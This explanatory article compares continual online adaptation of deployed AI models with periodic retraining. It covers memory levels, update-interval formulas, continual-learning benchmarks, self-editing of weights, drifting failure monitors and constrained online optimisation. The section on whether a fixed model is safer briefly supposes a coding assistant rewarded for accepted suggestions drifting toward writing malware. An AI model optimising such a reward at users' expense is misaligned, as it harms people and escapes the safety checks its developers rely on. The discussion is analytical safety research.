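# Online adaptation of deployed AI models under human-set constraints, compared with periodic retraining

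## What changes when a deployed model keeps learning

Most language models stay the same after they are released to users. In periodic retraining, the developer trains a newer version offline, tests it and eventually replaces the old model with it. In online adaptation, the system's parameters or stored information change automatically as people use it. Because these changes can make the system worse, its developer may set constraints in advance on what it may do, what it may learn from, or how much its behaviour may change. Many arrangements fall between periodic retraining and online adaptation, and at least one commercial coding model has learned from live use every few hours.

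### How developers make and release a model

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and training adjusts them. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, divides training into pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment.

In pre-training, the model reads a huge body of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). Its error on a token is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 when P is 0.5 and 0.11 when P is 0.9, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average error. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. Alignment usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called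 the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward comes from people's judgements of which answer is better, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers use it to discourage harmful replies. For a coding model, the reward can simply be whether the program passes its tests.

In the usual cycle, all this happens before release. For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, trained one version of that model with continued pre-training and then large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer then saves the trained model as a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at one moment), tests it and deploys it with the weights fixed. A successor replaces it some months later.

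In July 2026, the software company Cognition replaced its coding model SWE-1.6 with a successor, announced in *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026). The pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agentic coding, rose from 39.7% to 81.5% in one step. Much of that jump may have come from building SWE-1.7 on Kimi K2.7, an existing model whose coding version already passed 72.7% of the tasks. So retraining need not mean starting from nothing, and Chen and colleagues consider full pre-training too expensive to repeat each time the world's knowledge changes. Periodic retraining lets a developer choose a new base model and new data, and gives it time to examine the result before anyone uses it.

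Fixed weights also make test results easy to apply, because every user gets the same checkpoint that was tested in the laboratory. The drawback is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. A robot may train in one room for millions of steps, and then the lighting changes or an object is lighter than it was in training. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter of New York University's Center for Data Science, gives this example in its report on a method that lets a robot's model of its surroundings respond to such mismatches while the robot plans. A static model, whose weights and stored information do not change with use, will repeat the same mistake until someone replaces it.

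Further training can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 test problems in the programming language Python, and its developer then trains it for a week only on Rust, another language. Its Rust improves, but it now solves only 60 of the Python problems. The same weights serve both languages, and the week's training did not penalise the changes that damaged Python. This loss is not inevitable. Chen and colleagues also describe the opposite effect, backward transfer, in which learning a new task improves performance on an old one. Periodic retraining can also cause forgetting when it starts from existing weights, but its slower cycle gives the developer more time to notice.

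### Four levels of learning after release

"Learning after release" covers several distinct mechanisms, some already routine. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by where the learning is kept and how long it lasts. To illustrate the differences, suppose a user tells a coding assistant that a project indents its code with tabs instead of spaces.

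A **frozen** assistant follows the instruction in each request and keeps no trace of it for the next. A program that sends unconnected queries to a model with no memory attached is using a frozen assistant.

**Learning within a session.** The conversation stays in the context window, the text that the model can take into account when it answers. An assistant told to use tabs does so until the user closes the session, and the next session starts without that instruction. Ordinary chatbots have worked like this for years. A static model can do this too, because it changes neither the model's weights nor any lasting store.

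An assistant can keep a lesson across sessions by storing it in a file. For example, it writes "this project uses tabs" and reads the file again next week. Its weights don't change, so deleting the line removes the lesson. Products with this kind of memory are in wide use. Hornstein mentions two in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code keeps notes on users' preferences and feedback.

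The assistant's developer trains it on the reactions of many users, which changes its weights. If most of those users prefer tabs, the assistant may start to use tabs for people who never asked for them. The developer can't remove this preference by deleting a line, because it is spread across many weights that also affect other behavior.

A system can use several of these mechanisms at once. One with changing weights will normally have a context window and may also have a store of notes. Both the stored notes and the weights can be individual or shared. Copies of the same released system become less alike if each user has a separate memory, because users give them different work. If everyone shares one set of weights, the copies stay alike, but whatever the system learns from one group of users also affects all the others.

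There is less evidence for the top level in everyday products than for the other three. Cursor is a documented case. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that the company could release a new checkpoint trained on users' reactions as often as every five hours. But on November 19, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues) still described the normal language model as "trained once and frozen".

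One experiment shows that changing a model's weights no longer requires a training run. Researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, to its graded answers on practice problems in mathematics, and to a limited number of test runs of itself. They blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to work out by reasoning which weights to change. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen. In five of the first eight sessions that included a check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit and kept its original weights. Smaller models of the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Because the experiment used practice problems and every session started again from the original weights, it does not show what would happen if a model edited itself day after day on what its users gave it.

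### The state of a system that learns

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all four levels with one piece of notation. They call everything in the system that can affect its answers its internal state, *z*: the conversation so far, stored notes, the weights themselves. Leaving out their separate count of sessions, and writing *U* for the update mechanism, one interaction looks like this:

$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid z_t, x_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = U(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t)$$

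The user sends an input $x_t$. The system samples its output $y_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on both the input and the state. Feedback $r_t$ then comes from the outside world, for instance when the user keeps or deletes the suggested code. The update mechanism combines these into the next state. For a frozen system, the second equation reduces to $z_t = z_0$, meaning the state never changes after release.

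Suppose the invented assistant receives the request "format this file". At release, it might choose spaces 80% of the time and tabs 20%. After it has stored the note about tabs, it might choose tabs 99% of the time for the same request, because its state has changed. A test before release measures $p(\cdot \mid z_0, x)$, but a user three months later receives an answer drawn from $p(\cdot \mid z_t, x)$, where $z_t$ is the state at that time. How well the test result predicts that answer depends on how far the state has moved and in what direction. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raised the same difficulty in 2025, noting that many existing methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model.

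The equations contain a feedback loop, because the output $y_t$ can influence the next input. If the assistant recommends a software library, more of its users' projects will contain that library, and it will appear more often in the code the assistant learns from. This looks like independent evidence of what programmers like, even though the assistant's earlier advice contributed to it. A frozen system can influence its users in the same way, but the effects do not change the system until someone retrains it.

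Nobody can usefully inspect *z* directly, since it may hold billions of numbers, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose tracking a much smaller summary, which they call the behavioural profile. It contains the system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses a harmful request). The profile loses information, and they concede that no such profile can fully predict behaviour, but testers can measure it twice and compare the results.

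### From fixed weights to continuous change

Periodic retraining and online adaptation are the ends of a scale, which runs from weights that stay fixed for months to weights that change immediately with every interaction. Cursor's five-hour cycle falls in between, because the model learns from live use, but each user interacts with a fixed checkpoint that the company has tested before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider from their definition of continual learning, so Cursor's system only loosely fits their level of changing weights. The shorter the interval between updates, the closer such a system comes to continuous adaptation.

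Suppose the hypothetical coding assistant handles 100,000 interactions a day, spread evenly, and one set of weights serves all its users. Its developer can either leave the weights unchanged between major releases or update them every five hours.

| When the weights change | Interactions between changes | Changes in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 9,000,000 | 1 |
| Every day | 100,000 | 90 |
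| Every five hours | about 20,800 | 432 |
| After every interaction | 1 | 9,000,000 |

In the table's last row, a change would arrive every 0.86 seconds, which leaves no time for human review and hardly any for an automatic test. If changes arrive every five hours, a team can run a fixed set of automatic tests, but it will not repeat months of expert examination for each of the 432 changes in 90 days. A single change every 90 days leaves time for that examination, but a fault that users expose in the first week may last through nearly nine million more interactions unless the developer intervenes early.

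Suppose that before release, the invented assistant's testers send it a collection of harmful requests, such as one for a program that steals passwords, and it complies with 1% of them. This figure doesn't measure how common harmful requests are among the 100,000 daily interactions. If the developer leaves the assistant static, the same test will give roughly 1% again next month, apart from chance variation in its answers. The figure can still go out of date, because distribution shift may bring kinds of harmful request that the collection lacks, as users invent new ones.

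If the developer switches on the five-hour updates, the 1% applies only to the checkpoint that the testers examined. They measure later versions against this reference checkpoint, and gradual movement away from its behaviour is called drift. The first update replaces the reference checkpoint in deployment after about 20,800 interactions. By day 90 the assistant has been updated 432 times, and if compliance has risen to 3%, the cause may be one bad update or small changes from many updates.

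## Choosing how often to update

The developer of the hypothetical coding assistant could change its weights every 90 days, every day or every five hours. Longer intervals leave users with an ageing model, while shorter ones increase the total burden of updating. If the developer can measure both drawbacks in the same units, it can find the best interval with a little calculus. It is harder to estimate those drawbacks and to find out whether more frequent updates would improve the system at all.

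### The costs of waiting and of updating

When conditions change, delaying an update makes a model less accurate. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) gives an example from vehicle maintenance. The developers trained a model on records from 2013 to 2020 to predict repair times. After they gave it five more passes of training on the first four months of 2021, its accuracy on the next four months rose from 19.55% to 34.08%. The developers call this online learning, but they suggest repeating it quarterly or half-yearly, so the result supports periodic retraining at least as much as online adaptation.

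Each update takes computation. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a small model forecasts the load on cloud computers, and one update takes three times as much computation as one prediction. Updating after every prediction therefore takes four times as much computation as running a static model. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) points out that updates also take engineers' time and risk breaking a working service.

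Testing an update can take almost no extra work or a great deal. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast training jobs will run on different hardware. It retrains every night on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, and the most recent day serves as the test. This works because the true speed of every job eventually becomes known. When a coding assistant helps someone write a program that steals passwords, no later measurement exposes the mistake. To test for this, the developer has to assemble such requests, run them and judge the answers, and some of the judging needs people.

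Frequent updates also force users to relearn how a tool behaves. In insurance, a new pricing model can change a customer's premium even when nothing about the customer has changed. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a transparent pricing model's structure changes between versions, but it considers only periodic retraining.

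A bad update can also do harm before anyone notices it. If the hypothetical assistant updates every five hours and its developer takes five days to find a fault, the assistant will have handled 500,000 interactions by then, and another 24 updates will have built on the faulty weights.

### A rule for the interval

Suppose that each day of age adds an amount $d$ to the assistant's daily loss, measured in money or in anything else that the developer can compare with the cost of an update. Just after an update this loss is zero. After $T$ days it is $dT$, so it averages $dT/2$ over the interval. Each update costs $c$, which comes to $c/T$ per day. The total daily cost is

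$$K(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}.$$

It is lowest where its derivative, $-c/T^2 + d/2$, equals zero:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{d}}.$$

With $d = 1$ and $c = 50$, the best interval is 10 days, and the daily cost is 10, split equally between updates and staleness. With $c = 0.5$, the best interval is one day and the daily cost falls to 1. The developer doesn't need precise estimates. In the first example, an interval of 5 or 20 days, which is off by a factor of two, raises the daily cost by only a quarter, to 12.5. The best interval is proportional to the square root of $c$, so the developer would have to misjudge $c$ by a factor of four to be that far off.

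The $c$ in this formula is the whole cost of an update. If training accounts for 10 of the 50 units and safety tests for 40, making training free would shorten the best interval only from 10 days to 8.9. Daily updates are justified only if training and tests together cost no more than 0.5 units. For updates every five hours, the limit is about 0.02, less than a two-thousandth of the original 50. A developer who updates that often must have greatly reduced the cost of testing too, unless the model ages much faster than in this example or the developer has accepted weaker tests.

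The same formula should include the expected damage from faults that updates introduce. If one update in 50 introduces a fault that costs 100 a day and lasts five days, the expected damage is 10 per update. This raises the cost of an update from 0.5 to 10.5, and the best interval from one day to 4.6 days. This calculation assumes that every update is equally risky, however small it is. If the risk instead grows in proportion to the amount of learning in the update, ten small updates carry the same total risk as one update ten times as large, and faults give no reason to wait longer. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the system, and a developer can only find out by recording what goes wrong after each update.

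The formula also assumes steady ageing. A sudden change, such as a new version of a popular library, raises a different question: will the new conditions last long enough to repay an update? *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) derives a break-even time for models that process radio signals. In its simplest form, an update costs $C$ and takes $\tau$ days to prepare while the old model carries on. It then lowers the daily loss from $\ell_{\text{old}}$ to $\ell_{\text{new}}$, and it pays if the new conditions last longer than

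$$\tau + \frac{C}{\ell_{\text{old}} - \ell_{\text{new}}}.$$

An update that costs 50, takes two days and cuts the daily loss from 10 to 5 breaks even after 12 days. If the disturbance will be over in a week, the developer should not update the model.

### Placing a limited number of updates

Equal intervals are a natural choice when a model goes out of date at a steady rate. But when the model is new and the world isn't changing, retraining helps only by adding data, and each new example helps less than the one before. *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* (Sima, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how few retrainings such a model needs. In the paper's setting, a model makes $N$ predictions one after another and receives the correct answer after each. The developer can retrain it only a limited number of times and wants to minimize the total loss. The examples are drawn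 independently from one distribution, and some model in the permitted family would get every answer right.

If more data never increases a model's expected error, retraining after examples 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives at most twice the total loss of retraining after every example. Let $L(t)$ be the expected error of a model trained on $t$ examples. Between examples 8 and 16, the doubling schedule makes eight predictions with a model whose error is $L(8)$, for a loss of $8L(8)$. A model retrained after every example makes four predictions between examples 4 and 8, each with an error of at least $L(8)$, so its loss there is at least $4L(8)$, half as much. The same comparison works for the other stretches.

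Under this schedule, the invented assistant would be retrained only 24 times during the nine million interactions it handles in 90 days. The first twelve retrainings would fall within the first half hour, and the last two would be 42 days apart.

If the error falls as a power of the amount of data, $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1, even fewer retrainings are enough, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of $N$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and 10,000 predictions, there are three, after examples 135, 1,584 and 5,411. Sima and colleagues tried this schedule on images of handwritten digits. Over 10,000 images, their network made three to four times as many mistakes as one that took a small training step after every image. Because the theory ignores constant factors, this still counts as matching continual training. The schedule needs far fewer updates, but a developer whose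 users suffer from each mistake might not consider the two equivalent.

The assumption of an unchanging world matters most for deployed systems, and Sima and colleagues relax it in two ways. For a distribution that changes abruptly a limited number of times, their algorithm tracks the losses since the last retraining. If they exceed what the learning curve would explain, it treats the distribution as changed, drops the older data and restarts the schedule. For a distribution that shifts a little at every step, by at most $\gamma$, the number of updates in their guarantee grows roughly as $N\gamma^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of predictions. With $\gamma$ at one in a million, that is about one update per hundred predictions, leaving out constants and logarithms. Under constant change, the number of updates therefore grows in proportion to the time in service, which removes the large savings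 possible in an unchanging world.

They also prove that no schedule works well for every learning problem. With only two updates allowed, they construct two problems for which any rule based only on the model's losses, without information about which problem it is being used on, does badly on at least one. Its loss there exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows as a power of $N$. A developer therefore has to know something about how the model learns before choosing a schedule. The theory also counts every retraining the same, however much data it uses, and assumes that the model receives the right answer after every prediction, which rarely happens with a coding assistant. This assumption matters because guarantees for systems that learn from their errors depend heavily on what feedback arrives, and when.

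Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, let recent losses decide the timing and keep the average spending within a budget. Their rule keeps a running debt, $Q$. If an update costs $\lambda$ and the budget allows $\bar\lambda$ per step, the debt evolves as

$$Q_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; Q_t + \lambda\pi_t - \bar\lambda\},$$

where $\pi_t$ is 1 if the model updates at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The model updates when

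$$V\hat G_t > \lambda Q_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda^2 - 2\bar\lambda\lambda\right).$$

Here $\hat G_t$ estimates how much an update would help, and $V$ sets how much performance matters relative to the budget. In the experiments, $\hat G_t$ combines how far the current loss is above the lowest loss so far with how much the loss has risen since the previous step.

For an update cost of 1 and a budget of 0.1 per step, the threshold starts at 0.4. One update adds 0.9 to the debt and raises the threshold to 1.3, and nine steps without an update bring it back to 0.4. A second update can immediately follow the first only if the estimated benefit is much larger. The rule therefore saves budget in calm periods for updates when the loss jumps.

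The experiments used PACS, a collection of pictures from several visual domains, and a similar collection of digits. Each run had 250 steps, and new domains replaced the old data in four patterns. The table compares the average accuracy of RCCDA with that of updating every tenth step.

| How new data arrived | PACS, RCCDA | PACS, fixed | Digits, RCCDA | Digits, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sudden bursts | 72.8% | 65.1% | 77.6% | 69.8% |
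| At random times and rates | 73.0% | 55.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| Slowly, from some point on | 72.0% | 65.5% | 74.6% | 72.7% |
| Slowly, in waves | 67.0% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% |

Timing mattered most when the change was abrupt. When the digits changed slowly, the advantage of one or two points was much smaller than the variation between runs, and a fixed schedule would have done about as well. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* reports a similar advantage for a learned policy over a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, in a setting where the correct answers arrive late.

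Piaseczny and colleagues prove that any budget overrun shrinks towards zero over a long run, assuming that the loss is smooth and bounded, that the noise in training is limited and that the data change by a bounded amount per step. But the proof covers an ideal rule that uses the next step's data, whereas the working rule relies on estimates from past losses. Their objective also counts only performance on current data. They say the method suits changes that don't recur, because it does nothing to preserve old skills. If a coding assistant lost its Python skills during a month of Rust projects, this measure would not show the loss until Python requests returned.

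RCCDA chooses between updating and doing nothing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds the options of alerting a person and going back to an earlier version, each with its own cost. Adding these options seems right for a deployed system, because the last update may have caused a sudden rise in errors, and more training on the same data could make them worse.

Factories already combine scheduled checks with triggers for retraining. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026), a program checks each site's models once a week. It retrains them if performance has fallen past a set limit, if the equipment has changed or if enough new data have accumulated. Several candidates are then compared on past data, and only the best one advances.

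### How much systems gain from experience

All of these schedules rest on the assumption that an update improves the model. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience helps language models at all. Its benchmark, CL-Bench, has six series of related problems in fields such as software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading table names, and it earns a higher reward for making fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

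A strong model could score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. The difference, divided by the room for improvement, is the normalised gain:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{experienced}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

A system that scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

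The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window, gained about that much (25.4%). The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it wrote itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 20.2% at the same cost with Mem0, a product that extracts and retrieves memories automatically. ACE, which maintains a written playbook, cost more than three times as much and gained 8.6%. In the series on disease studies, hardly anything could be learned in practice, although experts had confirmed that the pattern existed. A common failure was to settle on a conclusion early and keep it after feedback had shown it to be wrong.

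Given these results, developers should expect less from the interval formula, because it assumes that each update removes all the loss from age. An update that stores a wrong lesson takes as many resources as a useful one and may leave the system worse. However, CL-Bench's series contain only tens of problems, far fewer than a deployed assistant handles in a day, and Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights. The models they tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may learn better from the same experience.

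Results are more favourable for two commercial systems that do change their weights or stored estimates, both described in *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026). Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, handles more than 400 million requests a day and repeats a cycle of release and data collection every one and a half to two hours. It came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers with riders using an algorithm that updates itself from the outcomes of its matches. *Position* reports millions of additional rides a year and more than $30 million in extra annual revenue.

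Lyft's gain is good evidence that adaptation can help, partly because the company measured it by alternating between the old and new algorithms in live service. The Tab figures are harder to interpret. They don't show what monthly retraining on the same user reactions would have achieved, so they provide little evidence about the value of a two-hour interval. The formula also omits a technical reason for Tab's interval. Tab's training method needs reactions to the current version's suggestions, because once the weights change, older reactions no longer give an accurate direction for the next update. A developer who chooses this kind of training therefore has to update often, however slowly the world changes.

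### Whether a fixed model is safer

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed system should never stop learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward signal and its environment is too complex to master in advance. They accept fixed systems in other cases, such as a checkers program that has solved the game. They also reject the common view that a fixed model is safer, citing four ways in which a system's situation changes after release.

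A system's own actions change the situations it faces next, as when Lyft sends a driver across town or a coding assistant makes a library more common by recommending it. The environment also changes by itself, through seasons, worn machinery or new regulations. People revise their goals, including their safety rules. Some situations, including rare and disastrous ones, could not have been covered by any finite training. A fixed system will therefore either get worse, possibly in dangerous ways, or need people to intervene, which the researchers argue carries risks too. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning did not.

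The premise is sound, and the vehicle-repair figures are consistent with it, but the four kinds of change don't support continual learning equally well. Worn joints and new library versions are the clearest cases, because new data show what has changed. When the system's own actions cause the change, learning from the results can reinforce the original bias. A new safety rule won't appear in users' reactions, so someone has to add it to the reward. If the system has to experience a rare disaster before it can learn from it, the learning comes too late to prevent that damage.

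A system can also perform better without becoming safer. Behdin and colleagues define the best system as the one that scores highest on its performance measure, or reward. If a coding assistant's reward is how often programmers accept its suggestions, its score can improve while it becomes more likely to write malware, because the person who asked for malware will accept it. Their argument covers safety only to the extent that the reward does, and they restrict the argument to cases where the reward "exists and can be trusted".

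The argument for a fixed model is that every user has the checkpoint that the developer tested. Developers can take their time to list its failures, and when someone reports a fault, they can reproduce it. Behdin and colleagues state this argument fairly and reply that the world keeps changing after the model is tested. They are right that test results go out of date either way. But with an adapting model, the developer has to track changes in the system as well as in the world, and the two can interact.

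Continual updating can make a safety monitor better or worse, depending on when it updates. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares monitors that warn when a robot is about to fail at a task. On one set of simulated tasks, a monitor that adjusted its alarm threshold only after successful attempts gave early warning of 48% of failures, compared with 39% for a fixed monitor, and raised fewer early false alarms. When the researchers let it adjust after every attempt, it caught 29% of failures by the end of the attempt instead of 94%, presumably because it had come to treat failure as normal. Even when it adjusted only after successes, it raised false alarms on 19% to 37% of successful attempts under several shifts at once, compared with under 9% otherwise.

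Behdin and colleagues' advice for practitioners moves some way towards the opposing view. They recommend continual testing and a fallback version to take over if the learner goes wrong. They also accept that periodic retraining is a legitimate way of learning, and that their real disagreement is over who decides when and how to update. The two positions are therefore closer than their paper's title suggests, since a fallback is useful only if someone has tested it and kept it fixed.

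Fast updates also allow fast repairs. Behdin and colleagues suggest that a continual learner may be able to adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch, though they offer no experiment on this. The same reasoning applies to faults in alignment. Suppose users find a new kind of harmful request, and the hypothetical assistant complies with two of the ten it receives each day. The developer notices on day 10. If the repair waits for the scheduled release on day 90, the assistant will comply another 160 times. With a five-hour update cycle, the expected number is below one.

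Few developers would wait 80 days, however. They could train a repair at once, test it for three days and release it outside the schedule, and the assistant would comply with about six more harmful requests in the meantime. If the developer of the five-hour system also requires three days of tests for a change to safety behaviour, the two systems would do equally well. A fast repair depends on having a training and release process ready to run, which the developer of a fixed model can also maintain. Automatic learning from users would not help with this repair, because the users who send the harmful requests are pleased with the answers.

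## When mistakes can be corrected afterwards

Fast updates let a developer correct a mistake soon after it appears. Online learning theory formalizes this idea with bounds on the total loss of a system that acts, receives feedback and adjusts, even in the worst case. These bounds cover totals over many decisions, so their usefulness depends on how much harm a single decision can do.

### Regret

Suppose the invented assistant adjusts only one number, the confidence it must have before it shows a suggestion. A low threshold annoys programmers with bad suggestions, and a high one withholds good ones. Over 1,000 requests, the assistant's losses add up to 260. Looking back, its developer finds that the best fixed threshold would have lost 230. The difference, 30, is the regret:

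$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

Here $x_t$ is the choice in round $t$ and $f_t$ gives the loss of every possible choice in that round. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls an algorithm "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round falls towards zero. This has to hold even if an adversary picks the losses.

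The strategy of always using the choice that would have been best so far can fail badly, as an example in the textbook shows. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be $-0.5x$ in the first round and then alternate between $x$ and $-x$. From the second round on, the choice that was best over the earlier rounds is always the worst for the current one, so the strategy loses 1 every time, while a fixed choice of 0 would have lost nothing. A developer who refitted a model to all past data after every interaction would be following this strategy.

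Online gradient descent avoids the problem by moving only a little each time. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) credits the algorithm to Martin Zinkevich. After each round, it computes the gradient $g_t$, which points in the direction where that round's loss rises fastest, and takes a step of size $\eta$ the other way. If the step leaves the permitted range, the algorithm moves to the nearest permitted point. This is called projection, written $\Pi$:

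$$x_{t+1} = \Pi(x_t - \eta g_t).$$

The proof of its guarantee follows the distance between the current choice and the best fixed choice, $u$. Before projection, the new squared distance is

$$\|x_t - \eta g_t - u\|^2 = \|x_t - u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (x_t - u) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2,$$

and projection never increases it. Suppose the losses are also convex, which means that a straight line between two points on a loss's graph never runs below the graph. Then the excess loss in one round, $f_t(x_t) - f_t(u)$, is at most $g_t \cdot (x_t - u)$. If no gradient is larger than $G$, rearranging gives

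$$f_t(x_t) - f_t(u) \le \frac{\|x_t - u\|^2 - \|x_{t+1} - u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

So apart from the small last term, a round can be costly only if it brings the choice closer to $u$, and the choice cannot keep getting closer for ever. In the sum over all $T$ rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and the last. If no two permitted choices are more than $D$ apart, what remains is

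$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}.$$

This bound has the same form as the cost formula for the update interval. The best step size is $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, and the bound becomes $DG\sqrt{T}$. With $D = G = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the best step size is 0.01 and the total regret is at most 100, or 0.01 a round. Over a million rounds, the bound rises to 1,000 in total but falls to 0.001 a round. Doubling the best step size raises the bound for 10,000 rounds only to 125. A developer who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance can shrink the steps over time, which makes the bound 1.5 times as large.

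Low regret means only that the learner did nearly as well as the best fixed choice, which may itself have been poor, especially if conditions changed. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares the learner with a moving target instead. Its regret bound is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $P$ is the total distance the target moves. Over 10,000 rounds, a total movement of 99 raises the bound tenfold, to about 1,000, ignoring constant factors. If the target moves by a similar amount in every round, the bound grows in proportion to $T$ and guarantees nothing useful.

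### Constraints that hold only in total

A learner with low regret may still make harmful choices if they reduce its loss. To prevent this, the developer can add a constraint $h(x) \le 0$. For example, if an assistant may comply with at most 1% of harmful requests, $h$ is its current compliance rate on such requests minus 1%.

Projection can enforce such a constraint in every round, but it takes a lot of computation when the permitted choices form a complicated shape. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011) therefore requires only that the sum of $h(x_t)$ over all rounds be no more than zero, or close to it.

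A fixed penalty for violations is not enough. If it costs 2 per unit of excess and the losses reward each unit with 3, the learner will violate the constraint every time. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed penalty, some problem makes either the regret or the violation grow in proportion to $T$. Their own algorithm adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ as it goes:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(h(x_t) - \delta\eta\lambda_t)\}.$$

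The penalty rises after violations and falls when the learner stays within the limit, much like the debt in RCCDA. The $\delta$ term keeps the penalty from growing so large that the learner's choices become unstable.

This gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and a total violation of order $T^{3/4}$. Over 10,000 rounds, again ignoring constant factors, the regret is 100 and the total violation is 1,000. Cutting the average violation to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many rounds. The violation exponent is high because a learner that breaks the constraint can do better than the best permitted choice, and the proof has to allow for the largest such gain in every round. Giving the algorithm a slightly stricter limit can bring the long-run violation to zero, but the regret then rises to order $T^{3/4}$.

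A long-run violation of zero still allows violations in single rounds, because safe rounds can cancel out bad ones in the sum. To prevent this, Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, bounded the sum of squared violations, which also gives large violations the most weight. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, distinguishes three measures. Terminal violation is the final total, budget violation is the largest total over any run of consecutive rounds, and hard violation is the sum of every excess, without offsetting for safe rounds. The table applies these measures to the invented assistant over 30 days, in percentage points above its 1% limit.

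| Measure | Rate alternates daily between 0% and 2% | 15 days at 0%, then 15 days at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal violation | 0 | 0 |
| Budget violation | 1 | 15 |
| Hard violation | 15 | 15 |

Hard violation is the right measure for harmful answers, because later safe answers don't undo the harm to someone whose password has been stolen, for example. Budget violation suits resources such as a battery, which the system can recharge after drawing too much.

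Later work has greatly reduced hard violation. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier*, trace the reduction from $T^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt{T}\log T$, which Sinha and Vaze reached in 2024, with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ throughout. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) gives one method that is nearly optimal for both random and adversarial constraints, without assuming that some choice satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

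When a choice consists of only two numbers, Balasundaram and colleagues prove that an algorithm published by Vaze and Sinha in 2025 keeps the violation to order $T^{1/3}$. The algorithm stores every constraint it has encountered and projects its choice onto the set of choices that satisfy them all. Each violation reduces the area or the perimeter of this set, so large violations cannot continue for long. Over the assistant's nine million interactions in 90 days, the three rates come to about 164,000, 48,000 and 208, ignoring constant factors. However, the last result applies only to two adjustable numbers, and a language model has billions.

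Under stronger assumptions, a learner can avoid violations altogether. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) guarantees no violations in any round if the constraints change slowly, but the regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$ or more.

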